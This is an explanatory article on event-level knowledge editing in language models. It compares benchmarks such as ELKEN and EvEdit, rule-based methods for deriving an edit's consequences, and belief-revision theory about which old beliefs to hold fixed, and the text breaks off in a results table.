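# Event-level knowledge editing: updating language models with new events that involve several entities

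## What knowledge editing is, and how an event differs from a single changed fact

Knowledge editing is the attempt to change a trained language model's answers on chosen matters while leaving its other answers as they were. A language model is a neural network that continues text. It learns to do so from a very large collection of writing, and in the process it absorbs many facts about the world, which are stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). These facts don't update after training ends. A model whose training text ends in the spring of 2022 will keep naming Boris Johnson as British prime minister unless somebody intervenes. Training it again on newer text would help, but Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MQuAKE* that retraining from scratch is often not an option. Editing is meant as an alternative that takes less computation.

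Most work on knowledge editing corrects one fact at a time. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) looked at how researchers had tested twelve recent methods and found that all were tested on single facts and none of them on events. But news mostly comes as events. When two banks merge or a president loses office, several facts change at once, and so does what a sensible person would expect to happen next. In event-level knowledge editing, each edit is a description of an event, and the model has to work out the consequences.

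### One footballer, one triple

In 2023 Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami. Researchers usually write the resulting fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Messi, member of, Inter Miami). Wikidata, the public database from which several test sets draw their facts, stores its contents in this form.

An edit in this format keeps the subject and the relation and changes the object, as in (Messi, member of, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami). *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls an edit a modification if the model already held the old fact, and an injection if it held nothing on the point. Some relations take several objects at once, so adding a sibling leaves the existing ones in place, whereas a new club replaces the old one.

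After the edit, the model should give new answers to "Which club does Messi play for?" and, because Inter Miami belongs to Major League Soccer, "Which league does he play in?" The questions whose right answers an edit should change make up its scope. All other questions are out of scope, including many about Messi himself, such as where he was born.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, write the goal as a two-part rule. Let *f* be the model before the edit and *f′* the model after it, let *x* be a question, and let *y* be the answer that is right once the edit holds:

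- *f′*(*x*) = *y* when *x* is in scope;
- *f′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) when *x* is out of scope.

Reliability is the share of in-scope questions that the edited model answers correctly. Locality is the share of out-of-scope questions on which its answer stays the same as before the edit, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, if the model wrongly said before the edit that Messi was born in Buenos Aires, giving the same answer afterwards raises its locality score.

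Reliability can be measured per question or per edit. At the edit level, an edit counts only if the model answers every in-scope question correctly. If an edit has six in-scope questions and the model gets five right, reliability is 83 per cent at the question level but zero at the edit level. The stricter measure matters to anyone who wants a consistent model, since one outdated answer about Messi's league contradicts an updated one about his club.

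Papers in the field define "reliability" differently. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, use it only for the prompts that carried the edit, and they score rewordings ("generalization") and consequences ("portability") separately. Peng and colleagues use it for everything in scope. The broader usage is more natural for events, because no single question restates the whole event.

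### Where the new information goes

Editing methods can be grouped by where they put the new information. Locate-then-edit methods, the best known being ROME and MEMIT, find the layers where a fact appears to be stored and change the weights there. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the new information. Memory-based methods store the edits outside the model and retrieve the best match for each question. In-context editing puts the new information in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, on the assumption that someone already knows which piece of information the question needs.

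Variants include a second network that learns to predict the right weight changes, and extra parameters added alongside the original ones. Ren and colleagues note that part of the appeal of changing the weights directly is that the edited model takes no more computing resources to run than the original. In-context editing is highly idealised, according to He and colleagues, because in practice nobody supplies the relevant fact with each question.

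Locate-then-edit methods need a triple, with a subject to look for and an object to install, so Peng and colleagues left them out of their tests on events. Fine-tuning, retrieval and prompting can use any text, including a news report.

### What language researchers call an event

Research on events in text is older than knowledge editing, and much of its settled vocabulary goes back to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005), a manual for people who mark up news text by hand. In the manual, an event is "a specific occurrence involving participants", and it is often a change of state. Every event has a type, such as an election or an attack; a trigger, the word that most clearly expresses that the event happened; and participants, whose roles depend on the type. A sale, for example, has a buyer, a seller, a thing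 sold and a price. Most events also have a time and a place.

*MAVEN* (2020), a large collection of annotated events from many domains, mostly follows these definitions. *MAVEN-Arg* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) added the roles it lacked. One author and two linguists spent three years designing the roles, and the resulting catalogue has 162 event types and 612 roles. Peng and colleagues drew on this catalogue and the ACE one when they chose event types for editing.

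The table lists three events alongside the Messi triple. The election and the merger come from the ACE guidelines. The earthquake comes from *COfEE* (2021), another catalogue of event types, which has a class for natural disasters.

| Update | Trigger | Roles and what fills them | Time and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple: (Messi, member of, Inter Miami) | none | subject: Messi; object: Inter Miami | no slot for either |
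| Election: "Greg Lashutka was elected mayor of Columbus in 1993" | elected | person elected: Lashutka; position: mayor of Columbus; voters: not stated | 1993; Columbus |
| Merger: Parkhurst joins the owner of the magazine *Road & Track* to form Bond/Parkhurst Publishing | merged | organisations merged: Parkhurst and the other company | not stated |
| Disaster: "Magnitude 5 quake in southwestern China kills 4, injures 23" | quake | scale: magnitude 5; deaths: 4; injuries: 23 | time not stated; southwestern China |

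The election comes closest to a triple, since (Columbus, mayor, Lashutka) captures most of the information at the time. But that triple goes out of date when the next mayor takes office, even though the sentence about 1993 remains true. The triple also leaves out the previous mayor, whose job has just ended.

A merger is harder to express as a triple. It has at least two participants in the same role, and none is more obviously the subject than the others. It can also create a new organisation, which annotators following the ACE guidelines record as an additional event, the founding of an organisation. An editor working with triples would have to decide which company's entry to change and how to handle a new company that has no entry.

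The earthquake is an event the model has no record of, so there is no old object to overwrite and no earlier error to correct. The catalogue marks three events in that one sentence (the quake, the killing and the injuring), and southwestern China fills the place role in all of them. Roles are hard to assign in disasters. For accidents, Wang and colleagues stopped separating those who cause the harm from those who suffer it, because annotators could not reliably tell them apart, and labelled both "participant". In one of their examples, a helicopter shot down by its own side is both a participant and a loss.

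An event describes how the state recorded in a triple came about. Events and states are close enough that ACE annotators mark some states as events. For example, they count "They have been married for three years" as a mention of a wedding. Human readers can usually infer the state from the event easily, and event-level editing requires the model to do the same.

A text can also mention an event that did not take place. One ACE example of a merger is a planned merger with the airline KLM, but the talks collapsed. Annotators therefore record separately whether a text presents an event as actual, possible or denied. Knowledge editing research has so far dealt with the simpler case, in which the description is assumed to be true and the task is only to determine what follows from it.

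### The two claims of 2024

Two groups proposed editing with events in 2024, for somewhat different reasons, but both started from the observation that facts in the world change because something happens. Earlier work by Zhong and colleagues suggests that a list of changed triples is a poor record of what has happened. They wanted real changes to test on, so they compared the Wikidata of April 2021 with that of April 2023. Most differences were housekeeping, such as an encyclopaedia moving from the class "encyclopedia" to the class "written work", and they had to pick out by hand six relations whose changes were likely to reflect actual news.

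Peng and colleagues claim that a single event edit should update every fact the event entails. In their invented example, Messi leaves Inter Miami for Inter Milan. His club, league (now Serie A) and place of work all change. Inter Miami's captain, previously Messi, becomes unknown because the event doesn't specify a successor. Event editing needs only one sentence describing the transfer, while triple editing requires someone to find all these facts beforehand and enter them one by one, which is laborious.

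Peng and colleagues call this efficiency, and it does save work for whoever makes the edit. But the inference is left to the model, which must have stored the fact that Inter Milan plays in Serie A and must combine it with the transfer. Anyone who wants to check the result still needs the list of affected facts. The claim is therefore best read as a requirement for editing methods, and in 2024 it was an open question whether any method could meet it.

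Peng and colleagues also argue that an event edit should update expectations as well as facts. If Messi joins Inter Milan, the club's ticket revenue will probably rise. This is a tendency, a likely but uncertain consequence that no triple in a database will show on the day of the transfer. To predict it, the model needs common knowledge, here that a famous player draws crowds. Peng and colleagues consider the update incomplete if the model has learned of the transfer but still expects flat ticket sales. This seems to describe accurately what a well-informed person would do, but expectations are harder to test than facts. A paper by He and colleagues reused ELKEN, the benchmark that Peng and colleagues built, but dropped its questions about tendencies because the outcomes depend on much besides the event.

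The other group, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), focused more on ambiguity than on efficiency in *EVEDIT*. A triple without context often does not determine which related beliefs should change and which should stay. "Messi joined Inter Miami" implies that he now plays in Major League Soccer, but many edits have less clear consequences. In their view, a description of the event supplies the missing context.

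Earlier benchmarks also tested the consequences of edits, but the edits were to triples. MQuAKE tests changes to facts such as the name of the British prime minister, using questions that take two to four steps to answer, such as who is married to the prime minister. RippleEdits, the test set of Cohen and colleagues, checks how some 5,000 edits affect facts up to two steps away. Methods that rewrite weights did poorly. After editing with ROME, the model GPT-J recalled 88.3 per cent of the new facts in MQuAKE's invented edits but answered only 7.4 per cent of the multi-step questions, compared with 40.5 per cent before any edit. On RippleEdits, the simplest method, placing the new fact in the prompt, scored best.

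MQuAKE is still in use. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses 599 of its two-step cases. But according to Peng and colleagues' comparison, neither MQuAKE nor RippleEdits contains questions about tendencies or questions whose correct answer becomes "unknown".

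## Listing what an event changes, leaves alone and makes unknown

Anyone who wants to check an event edit needs an answer key, and writing the key means deciding what the event changes. Peng and colleagues define the task with three sets of questions for each event *e*:

- *F*ₑ contains the questions about facts that the event changes;
- *T*ₑ contains the questions about tendencies that the event changes;
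- *O*ₑ contains the questions whose answers the event leaves alone.

The two-part rule for edits then takes this form, with *f* and *f*ₑ as the model before and after the edit and *y*ₑ as the answer that is right once the event has happened:

- *f*ₑ(*x*) = *y*ₑ when *x* is in *F*ₑ ∪ *T*ₑ (that is, in either of the two sets);
- *f*ₑ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) when *x* is in *O*ₑ.

*y*ₑ can take the value "unknown", so a model fails if it keeps giving an answer that the event has made false, even if nobody yet knows the new answer. The definition assumes that the three sets already exist, but compiling them takes most of the effort.

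### A merger, worked through

Suppose company A buys company B from its owner, C, and B's chief executive leaves the same day, with no successor named. A's head office is in Canada and C's is in Germany.

Two checks sort most of the factual questions. The first is whether the event makes the old answer false. If it doesn't, the question belongs in *O*ₑ. If it does, the second check is whether a reader can work out the new answer from the announcement and general knowledge. If so, the new answer goes into the key. Otherwise, the answer in the key is "unknown".

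| Kind of consequence | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes directly | Who owns B? | C | A |
| Changes, but only background knowledge gives the answer | In which country does B's parent company have its head office? | Germany | Canada |
| Becomes unknown | Who is B's chief executive? | the person who has now left | unknown |
| Stays | When was B founded? | the founding year | the same year |
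| Expectation | Is B likely to cut office jobs in the next year? | no special reason to think so | more likely than before |

The lists of subsidiaries also change directly. A's list gains an entry and C's loses one, while the other entries on both stay the same.

The announcement doesn't mention Canada. To name the country of B's parent company, a model has to combine the sale with the location of A's head office, which it learned in training. A model that wrongly places A in the United States will get this question wrong even if it correctly identifies A as B's new parent.

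The announcement doesn't mention B's own headquarters either, but the old answer is still correct, because buying a company does not by itself move its offices. The chief executive's departure does make the old answer about who holds that job false. A model can err by still naming the departed chief executive or by treating everything about B as uncertain.

Answers to questions about the past also stay the same. After the sale, it is still true that C owned B the year before, so an answer key should distinguish "Who owns B?" from "Who owned B last year?"

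Expectations are harder to sort. Buyers often combine departments that do the same work, so job losses at B become more likely. How much more likely depends on A's plans, and C might have cut the same jobs. The formal definition still assigns a single right answer to a question about such expectations, as it does to a question about who owns B.

### How Peng and colleagues built the factual half of ELKEN

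ELKEN has one part on facts and one on tendencies. GPT-3.5 wrote the questions for the tendency part. For the factual part, Peng and colleagues wrote one list of consequences for each type of event, then filled in the names for each event.

They first chose 16 event types from the MAVEN and ACE catalogues that were likely to change facts, including election wins, marriages, divorces, deaths, resignations, stock market flotations, player transfers and acquisitions. They gave each type a template, which is a sentence with gaps. The template for an election win, for example, has gaps for the person who won the latest election and the country.

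Three authors then went through the event types and noted which Wikidata triples each type changes. They included a triple only if its subject filled one of the event's roles and the triple changed "definitively". One author combined the three sets of notes. For a transfer, the published example lists the player's club, league, coach, and city and country of residence as changed, and the shirt number as unknown. For an election, it lists the winner's position, office, and cities of work and residence as changed, adds the outgoing leader to the country's record of previous heads of state, and marks the outgoing leader's office as unknown.

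For each event type, the group then sampled 100 entities of the right kind from Wikidata, favouring those that Wikipedia mentions often, and removed absurd results such as a dead footballer changing clubs. Putting Nikki Haley and the United States into the election template, for example, gives an event in which Haley wins the presidency. One listed consequence is that the winner works in the country's capital, which Wikidata gives as Washington, D.C. A question template then produces "Which city does Nikki Haley work in?", with Washington, D.C. as the answer. For the out-of-scope questions, the group sampled five triples about the participants, using only relations that were not on the list of consequences.

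Finally, GPT-3.5 rewrote each completed template as a news item of one to five sentences. It was instructed to keep all the names, dates and places, and to ignore its own knowledge of whether the event had happened.

The result is 841 event edits with 6,449 factual questions. The paper's main text lists 3,307 of these as in scope and 3,142 as out of scope, but its table of statistics has the two totals the other way round. The table is almost certainly right, because the paper elsewhere gives 10,999 in-scope questions for the whole of ELKEN, the sum of 3,142 factual and 7,857 tendency questions. If so, each event has between three and four in-scope factual questions on average.

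Seven of the event types, including acquisitions, are for training, and the other nine are for testing. Because the types don't overlap, a method can't do well merely by learning the lists of consequences from training. The test portion has 2,171 in-scope factual questions, and the right answer to 797 of them is "unknown". Peng and colleagues also marked 393 questions as needing background knowledge. They checked 200 questions by hand and found little noise.

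### What a handwritten list leaves out

This procedure takes little work and is consistent, and listing consequences by event type seems sound. But some of the entries are less definite than the restriction requires. Not all footballers live in their club's city. The winner of an American presidential election takes office in January, and the outgoing president remains in office until then. In a country with a monarch, winning an election doesn't make anyone head of state. A model could lose marks for answering such questions carefully.

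The restriction to direct participants also leaves out changes to entities outside the event. If B has a subsidiary, D, then A is now D's ultimate owner, but D takes no part in the sale. Cohen and colleagues do test such cases for single facts. In one of their examples, adding a sibling for the musician Prince also changes the answer to a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. They define the ripple effect of an edit as all the triples a model must add, alter or delete to match the new state of the world, and the edit's severity as the number of those triples. Their tests stop at two steps because this number can be very large. They also use a fixed set of relations, because people have to write the templates and logical rules for each one. Peng and colleagues likewise wrote a question template for each relation by hand.

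A fixed set of relations leaves out any effect of an event that those relations can't express. After a sale, for example, a bank may have the right to demand early repayment of B's loans, and B's employees may move to a different pension scheme. These effects can matter more to the people involved than most of what Wikidata records about a company. The merger also combines two of ELKEN's event types, an acquisition and a resignation, which ELKEN treats as separate edits because it uses one template per event type. Real announcements often combine events in this way.

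Omissions can also distort the measure of locality. The out-of-scope questions come from relations that the annotators did not list. If they overlooked a relation that the event changes, a question about it can end up in *O*ₑ, and a model that correctly updates its answer then gets a lower locality score.

A model can answer "unknown" correctly without having drawn any conclusion from the event, because the prompt for the factual test instructs models to reply "unknown" whenever they don't know the answer. For example, a model that never knew where the outgoing leader worked can give the expected reply without taking the election into account. GPT-3.5 was the only one of six models to do better on these questions than on those with a named answer, and a general tendency to reply "unknown" could be part of the reason. Comparing each answer with the one the model gave before the edit would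 help show whether the model inferred "unknown" from the event or never knew the answer.

### Rules mined from Wikidata

Some groups have tried to find the consequences automatically. Cheng, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing*, start from regularities in Wikidata. For many people in the database, the father's wife is also the mother, which suggests the rule

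father(z₀, z₁) ∧ wife(z₁, z₂) → mother(z₀, z₂).

Here ∧ means "and", and each z stands for a person. Their method, RULE-KE, has three steps:

1. A program called AMIE-3 searches Wikidata for rules of this form and attaches to each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to hold.
2. For each edit, RULE-KE looks for rules with a similar relation on the left-hand side. It measures similarity of meaning as a number, multiplies it by the rule's score, and keeps the rule if the product is above a threshold, which the group set at 0.8.
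3. It inserts the edit's subject and new object into the rule and fills the remaining places, first by searching the other edits and then by asking a language model. The right-hand side of the completed rule becomes an additional edit.

In one of the paper's examples, an invented edit makes Albert Einstein the American head of state. RULE-KE then uses the rule that a head of state's wife is the First Lady to derive that Elsa Einstein is now First Lady.

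For the merger, a rule linking a company's parent to the parent's country would produce the answer "Canada". The edit supplies the parent, A, and the language model supplies A's country. Working forwards along a rule like this is easier than working backwards. Cheng and colleagues also use a rule that a person's boss is the owner of the company they work for. When B changes owner, applying that rule means asking who works at B, which may have thousands of right answers. They found that backward steps often failed because the question had so many right answers, as with asking who holds American nationality.

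The test set built for RULE-KE has 2,947 questions based on 17 rules. Adding RULE-KE to TEMPLE-MQA, a method that stores edits in a memory and retrieves them as needed, raised accuracy on these questions from 37 to 65 per cent, with GPT-3.5 answering and one edit at a time. This test suits RULE-KE because the 17 rules, like the method's own rules, came from mining Wikidata. On questions from MQuAKE, which other researchers had written without those rules, accuracy rose only from 75 to 81 per cent. The extra edits also made the memory about 3.9 times as large, and accuracy fell slightly on questions that no edit affected, probably because the right entry had become harder to find.

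RULE-KE records each derived fact as a change from an empty slot to a new object, so it can add a First Lady but cannot mark B's chief executive as now unknown. In ELKEN's test portion, "unknown" is the answer to more than a third of the in-scope factual questions.

The rules also describe how facts fit together at one moment, not how they change. If Tom's father remarries, the rule about fathers and wives gives Tom a new mother. Two more of the 17 rules derive a person's nationality from the country of their birthplace, and their native language from the official language of their country. Both are reasonable guesses about a stranger, but when a town passes from one country to another, the people born there don't all change nationality.

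In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) filtered the rules more carefully. They mined 3,120 candidates from Wikidata and kept about 180 after a language model judged how generally each one holds. They then edited the derived facts into the model along with the original fact. On the RippleEdits questions about logical consequences, Llama-3-8B's accuracy after editing with MEMIT rose from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent.

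They also checked whether missing background knowledge explained the low starting score by testing MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, only on questions whose intermediate facts were already in the model. Without the rules, accuracy was still only 19.5 per cent. The models evidently had the facts but failed to combine them, which supports listing consequences explicitly more than it supports teaching the model more facts.

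Even a sound rule can leave the outcome open. If Alice and Carol become siblings, the rule that siblings share a father allows two updates. Either Alice now has Carol's father or Carol now has Alice's, depending on who adopted whom. Dong and colleagues store both possibilities and leave the choice to a user or another program. A sentence describing the adoption would settle the question, which is a fairly strong argument for starting from the event. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that Wikidata has gaps, that their filter drops rules that hold only under certain conditions, and that the number of derived edits may grow exponentially as the set of rules grows.

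### Real changes and invented ones

One can also wait for an event to happen and see what changes. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) compares Wikidata at two dates and labels each fact as new, obsolete or static. One of its categories, "Archive", covers cases in which every recorded answer has become obsolete and no new one has appeared. This is close to ELKEN's "unknown", but it also includes cases where no answer exists. A person who has just divorced has no spouse, whereas B presumably still has the post of chief executive and nobody has said who will fill it. A reduced version of the dataset has exactly one new and one obsolete fact per update, because existing editing algorithms could handle only replacements.

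Comparing databases avoids guesswork about an event's consequences, but it doesn't show which changes the event caused. If A buys B and happens to move its own head office in the same month, the comparison shows both changes but not whether the sale caused the move. Zhong and colleagues also found that much of what changes in Wikidata is only routine maintenance. *ViAdminShift* (2026) links changes to their cause by starting from one real event, Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, and testing whether a model that gets the headline right also gets the consequences for individual wards right.

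ELKEN's events are all invented, so a model is unlikely to know the answers beforehand, whereas real events soon enter the training text of newer models. But nobody can look up what happened after an invented event, so the answer key can be no better than the list of consequences it is based on.

Invented changes can also clash with the rest of what a model has learned. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an edit from MQuAKE that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which makes it unclear how a model should answer a question about the country's chances in the European football championship. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on invented edits to facts that come up often in Wikipedia, it answered only 17.86 per cent of questions about related facts correctly. ELKEN's events are mostly milder. A Haley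 presidency, for example, contradicts far less of what a model has learned than moving the United Kingdom to Oceania does. Still, ELKEN's low scores may partly reflect the same kind of conflict.

Zheng and colleagues instead invent events set between 2030 and 2035, where there are fewer existing facts to contradict. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, contains 41 networks of facts, each built around an event such as a World Cup or a typhoon. A language model drafted the networks using Wikidata as a pattern, and people then checked them for consistency, changing about 35 per cent of the entities. Some links connect an event to another event it causes, such as a typhoon that leads to floods in Okinawa. ELKEN's lists and the mined rules have no such links.

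The work took about 350 hours and covers six kinds of event. Zheng and colleagues leave company mergers to future work. The network for a single World Cup can contain more than 40,000 facts, including who the players' spouses are, but they estimate that only 20 to 50 facts per event are important enough to need inserting into a model. That is still many more than ELKEN's three or four questions about an event's factual consequences.

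## Deciding which old beliefs to hold fixed

Working out what an edit changes requires holding some old beliefs fixed. After the merger, we can conclude that B's parent company has its head office in Canada only if we assume that A's head office is still there. That assumption is safe, but with other edits, such as Liu and colleagues' example "the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", it is less clear which old beliefs to keep.

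Before this edit, a model holds that the tower is in France and that Tokyo is in Japan. There are three ways to combine these beliefs with the edit:

- Keep "Tokyo is in Japan", and the tower is now in Japan.
- Keep "the tower is in France", and Tokyo is now in France.
- Keep both, and the tower is in two countries at once, which is a contradiction.

Given the edit "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", most readers would conclude that the tower is now in Japan, but the edit is also consistent with Tokyo being in France. A description of what happened could settle which is true. If engineers rebuild the tower on Tokyo Bay, Tokyo is still in Japan, but if France renames Paris "Tokyo", the tower is still in France. Liu and colleagues call the old beliefs that hold throughout an edit its deduction anchor, and they expect an event description to supply it.

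### Knowledge, closure and the editing boundary

Liu and colleagues treat knowledge as a set of propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. A model counts as knowing a proposition if it gives the matching answer a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is below one half. With ε at 0.1, for example, a model knows that Messi was born in Argentina if it gives "Argentina" a probability of at least 90 per cent after the words "Messi was born in". Two conflicting answers to the same prompt can't both reach this threshold, because their probabilities would total more than 1.

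The deductive closure of a set of propositions is everything that follows from them. From "Tom was born in New York" and "New York is in the United States", for example, it follows that Tom was born in the United States. Let Cl(*X*) be the closure of *X*, *K* what the model knows before the edit, *E* the edit, and *A* the anchor, which is a part of *K*. Editing then has three steps:

1. Work out the editing boundary, Cl(*A* ∪ *E*), which is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together.
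2. Collect in *D* every old belief that the boundary contradicts: *D* = {*p* ∈ *K* : ¬*p* ∈ Cl(*A* ∪ *E*)}, where ¬ means "not".
3. Remove *D* from the old beliefs, add the edit, and draw all the conclusions: *K′* = Cl((*K* \ *D*) ∪ *E*).

If the anchor is "Tokyo is in Japan", the boundary contains "the tower is in Japan" and therefore "the tower is not in France". The old belief that the tower is in France goes into *D*, and the edited model places the tower in Japan.

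An anchor also has to meet a consistency condition. The old beliefs that remain after *D* is removed must not imply anything that contradicts the boundary. In symbols, if *k* ∈ Cl(*K* \ *D*), then ¬*k* ∉ Cl(*A* ∪ *E*).

Nobody has a complete set of rules for inference in ordinary language, so the definition of closure for language models uses a language model as a judge. A statement follows from a set of propositions if the judge, with the set in its prompt, gives the statement a probability of at least 1 − ε. The judge can be a stronger model than the one being edited.

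This is practical, but the judge also uses its own background knowledge. Given only "the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", a good judge will conclude that the tower is in Japan, although the prompt doesn't mention Japan. Under this definition, even an empty anchor effectively includes the judge's background knowledge. The theorems below use ordinary logic, so they may not hold for a closure that depends on a judge.

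### The three theorems

The theorems concern edits that contradict some of what a model knows and also conflict with two old beliefs together, but not with either one alone. The tower edit, for example, is consistent with the tower being in France and with Tokyo being in Japan, but not with both at once.

Liu and colleagues' first result, which they call knowledge explosion, is that if an anchor breaks the consistency condition, every statement becomes part of the edited knowledge. The proof shows that when the condition fails, some statement follows from the remaining old beliefs while its negation follows from the anchor and the edit. Both end up in *K′*, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

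An empty anchor always breaks the condition (the no-anchor theorem). If no old beliefs are held fixed, the boundary contains only what follows from the edit alone. The edit alone contradicts neither "the tower is in France" nor "Tokyo is in Japan", so both beliefs remain, even though together they contradict the edit.

The max-anchor theorem covers the opposite policy of holding fixed every old belief that the edit alone doesn't contradict. This maximal anchor includes both beliefs about the tower and Tokyo, so it clashes with the edit too. Liu and colleagues attribute the empty anchor to most earlier editing work, which expects an edit to carry over only to rewordings of it. They attribute the maximal anchor to Cohen and colleagues' work on ripple effects.

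The proofs have a gap, because the explosion argument assumes that the anchor survives the edit, and the maximal anchor doesn't. The maximal anchor already contradicts the edit, so the boundary contains every statement along with its negation, and every old belief goes into *D*. Taken literally, the definition therefore gives a model that has forgotten everything except the tower's new location and its consequences, rather than one that accepts every statement. The maximal anchor is useless in either case, so the practical lesson still holds.

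Liu and colleagues also prove that a workable anchor always exists. They go through the old beliefs as a numbered list and keep each one that is consistent with the edit and with everything kept so far. But the result depends on the order of the list, so someone still has to choose an anchor, and the theory doesn't determine which one. If "Tokyo is in Japan" comes first, the tower moves to Japan, and if "the tower is in France" comes first, Tokyo moves to France.

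### What the older theory of belief revision adds

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this choice since the 1980s under the name "belief revision". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the dominant theory, AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. To revise a set of beliefs by a new statement, one first gives up enough old beliefs that the rest no longer imply that the statement is false, and then adds the statement.

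There are usually several ways to give up just enough old beliefs to avoid contradicting the new one. AGM theory uses a selection function to pick the best of the resulting sets and keeps only the beliefs they share. Logic restricts this selection but doesn't determine it. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how entrenched they are and giving up the least useful ones first. Far more of what people know depends on the location of Tokyo than on the location of one tower, which is probably why most readers change their belief about where the tower is.

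Picking a single set that gives up as little as possible has a strange result. Whenever the new statement contradicts an old belief, the revised set is maximal, meaning that it contains an answer to every question. *Logic for AI CM7 belief revision* (Tettamanzi, 2019) states this as a theorem.

For example, suppose a model has no belief about whether it rained in Tokyo on a certain day in 1950. Its belief that the tower is not in Tokyo implies both "the tower is not in Tokyo, or it rained that day" and "the tower is not in Tokyo, or it stayed dry that day". Once the tower is moved to Tokyo, the first statement implies rain and the second implies dry weather. A set of beliefs that gives up as little as possible keeps exactly one of these statements, so moving the tower also determines what the model believes about the weather that day.

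The anchor in Liu and colleagues' existence proof has this defect, because the procedure keeps adding beliefs until no more fit. Their consistency condition requires the defect whenever the old beliefs are logically closed. Both "or" statements remain unless the boundary settles the weather, and together they imply that the tower is not in Tokyo. This fits badly with the EvEdit benchmark, where the right answer to one question in five is "I don't know".

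The usual remedy is to use a belief base, which lists only beliefs held in their own right and leaves out those that merely follow from them. This excludes the two "or" statements, so "Tokyo is in Japan" works as an anchor, as one would expect.

But with a belief base, the right answer depends on why someone holds a belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob infers her vote from his belief that she will vote as her party does. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob doesn't. Similarly, two language models that give the same answers before an edit could justifiably give different answers afterwards, which a single answer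 key for all models doesn't allow for.

Language models are not logically closed. Dong and colleagues found that models often fail to combine facts they have. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the closed set in belief revision as what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they believe it. On that interpretation, Liu and colleagues' theory can still serve as a standard for judging edited models. It is less useful for predicting how the models will behave, since a contradiction may have no effect on a model that never combines the beliefs involved.

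The most useful idea for event editing is probably the distinction between revision and updating. Revision means learning something new about a world that has stayed the same, while updating means learning that the world has changed. Suppose someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If they learn that there is a book on the table, they can conclude that there is no magazine. If they learn instead that somebody has since put a book there, they can't conclude this, because a magazine may still be there too.

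Another example from Liu and colleagues, the edit "Messi is a Dutch citizen", has the same ambiguity. It could mean that he has always been Dutch, in which case he may have been born in the Netherlands, or that he moved there in 2024 and obtained citizenship, in which case he was still born in Argentina. Reporting an event makes it clear that the world has changed, which is enough reason to keep most beliefs about the past fixed.

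We can attach a date to each belief, so that "the tower was in France in 2020" and "the tower is in Tokyo in 2030" are compatible. Dates make it easier to choose which beliefs to hold fixed, but we still have to decide which facts continue from 2020 to 2030, such as Tokyo being in Japan.

The theory also covers contraction, in which a belief is dropped without a new one to replace it. After the resignation, a model should drop its old answer about B's chief executive in this way. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) studies the related problem of how models treat a conclusion after the evidence for it in the prompt has been withdrawn.

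### How EvEdit adds events to single facts

Liu and colleagues built EvEdit from CounterFact, a widely used set of 21,918 invented changes to single facts. GPT-3.5 first removed edits that no future event could bring about. One of these changed the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress who died in 2017, to English. For each of the remaining 15,157 edits, GPT-3.5 briefly described an event that would make it true.

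In the published example, the violinist Toko Yasuda discovers the piano in 2024, takes lessons and prepares a solo concert for 2025. GPT-3.5 also wrote five questions and answers for each event, including one question that can't be answered from the description. In this example, that question is how many hours a day she practises, and the right answer is "I don't know". The test used 500 events, and people who checked the generated data judged 96.4 per cent of the samples valid.

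This is an easy way to add context to an existing test set. But the answers to the four answerable questions about Yasuda, such as when she discovered the piano, appear almost word for word in the description. The undecided question is about a detail the text omits. None of the five requires a model to choose between competing anchors, as the question about Messi's birthplace does.

An event description can also leave unclear which old beliefs to hold fixed, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their Messi example includes his applying for and receiving Dutch citizenship, but not whether he gave up his Argentine citizenship. They test only whether he was an Argentine citizen in 2023, which the event can't affect. The same question about 2025 would have no clear answer.

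### Two tests of confidence

A language model can't give each of two conflicting answers a probability above one half, so it can't reproduce a knowledge explosion. Liu and colleagues suggest that its confidence in both answers will fall below the threshold instead. This doesn't follow from the theorems, because a model could also assign a high probability to one answer. They ran two tests, putting the edit in the prompt each time and leaving the model's weights unchanged.

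The first test used ten cities, including Montreal, Wuhan and Lagos. Three models were told, falsely, that each of these cities was near a city in another country, and were then asked which country the first city was in. The false statements lowered the probability of the most likely answer, apparently by more in the models that reason better.

The result is consistent with the hypothesis but has other possible explanations. Two cities can be near each other but in different countries, so the edit doesn't strictly contradict the model's existing knowledge. The baseline prompt also had no added text. Adding a true or irrelevant sentence might have lowered confidence too, and testing one would have shown how much of the drop comes from the conflict.

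The second test compared a model's confidence when it had the event description with its confidence when it had only the original fact. For each question, whether written from an event description or from a triple alone, the group sampled five answers and averaged their log probabilities, which are closer to zero when the model is more certain.

| Model | Source of the questions | More certain with the event | More certain with the triple | Similar |
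|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | event | 86.4% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | event | 79.6% | 19.2% | 1.2% |
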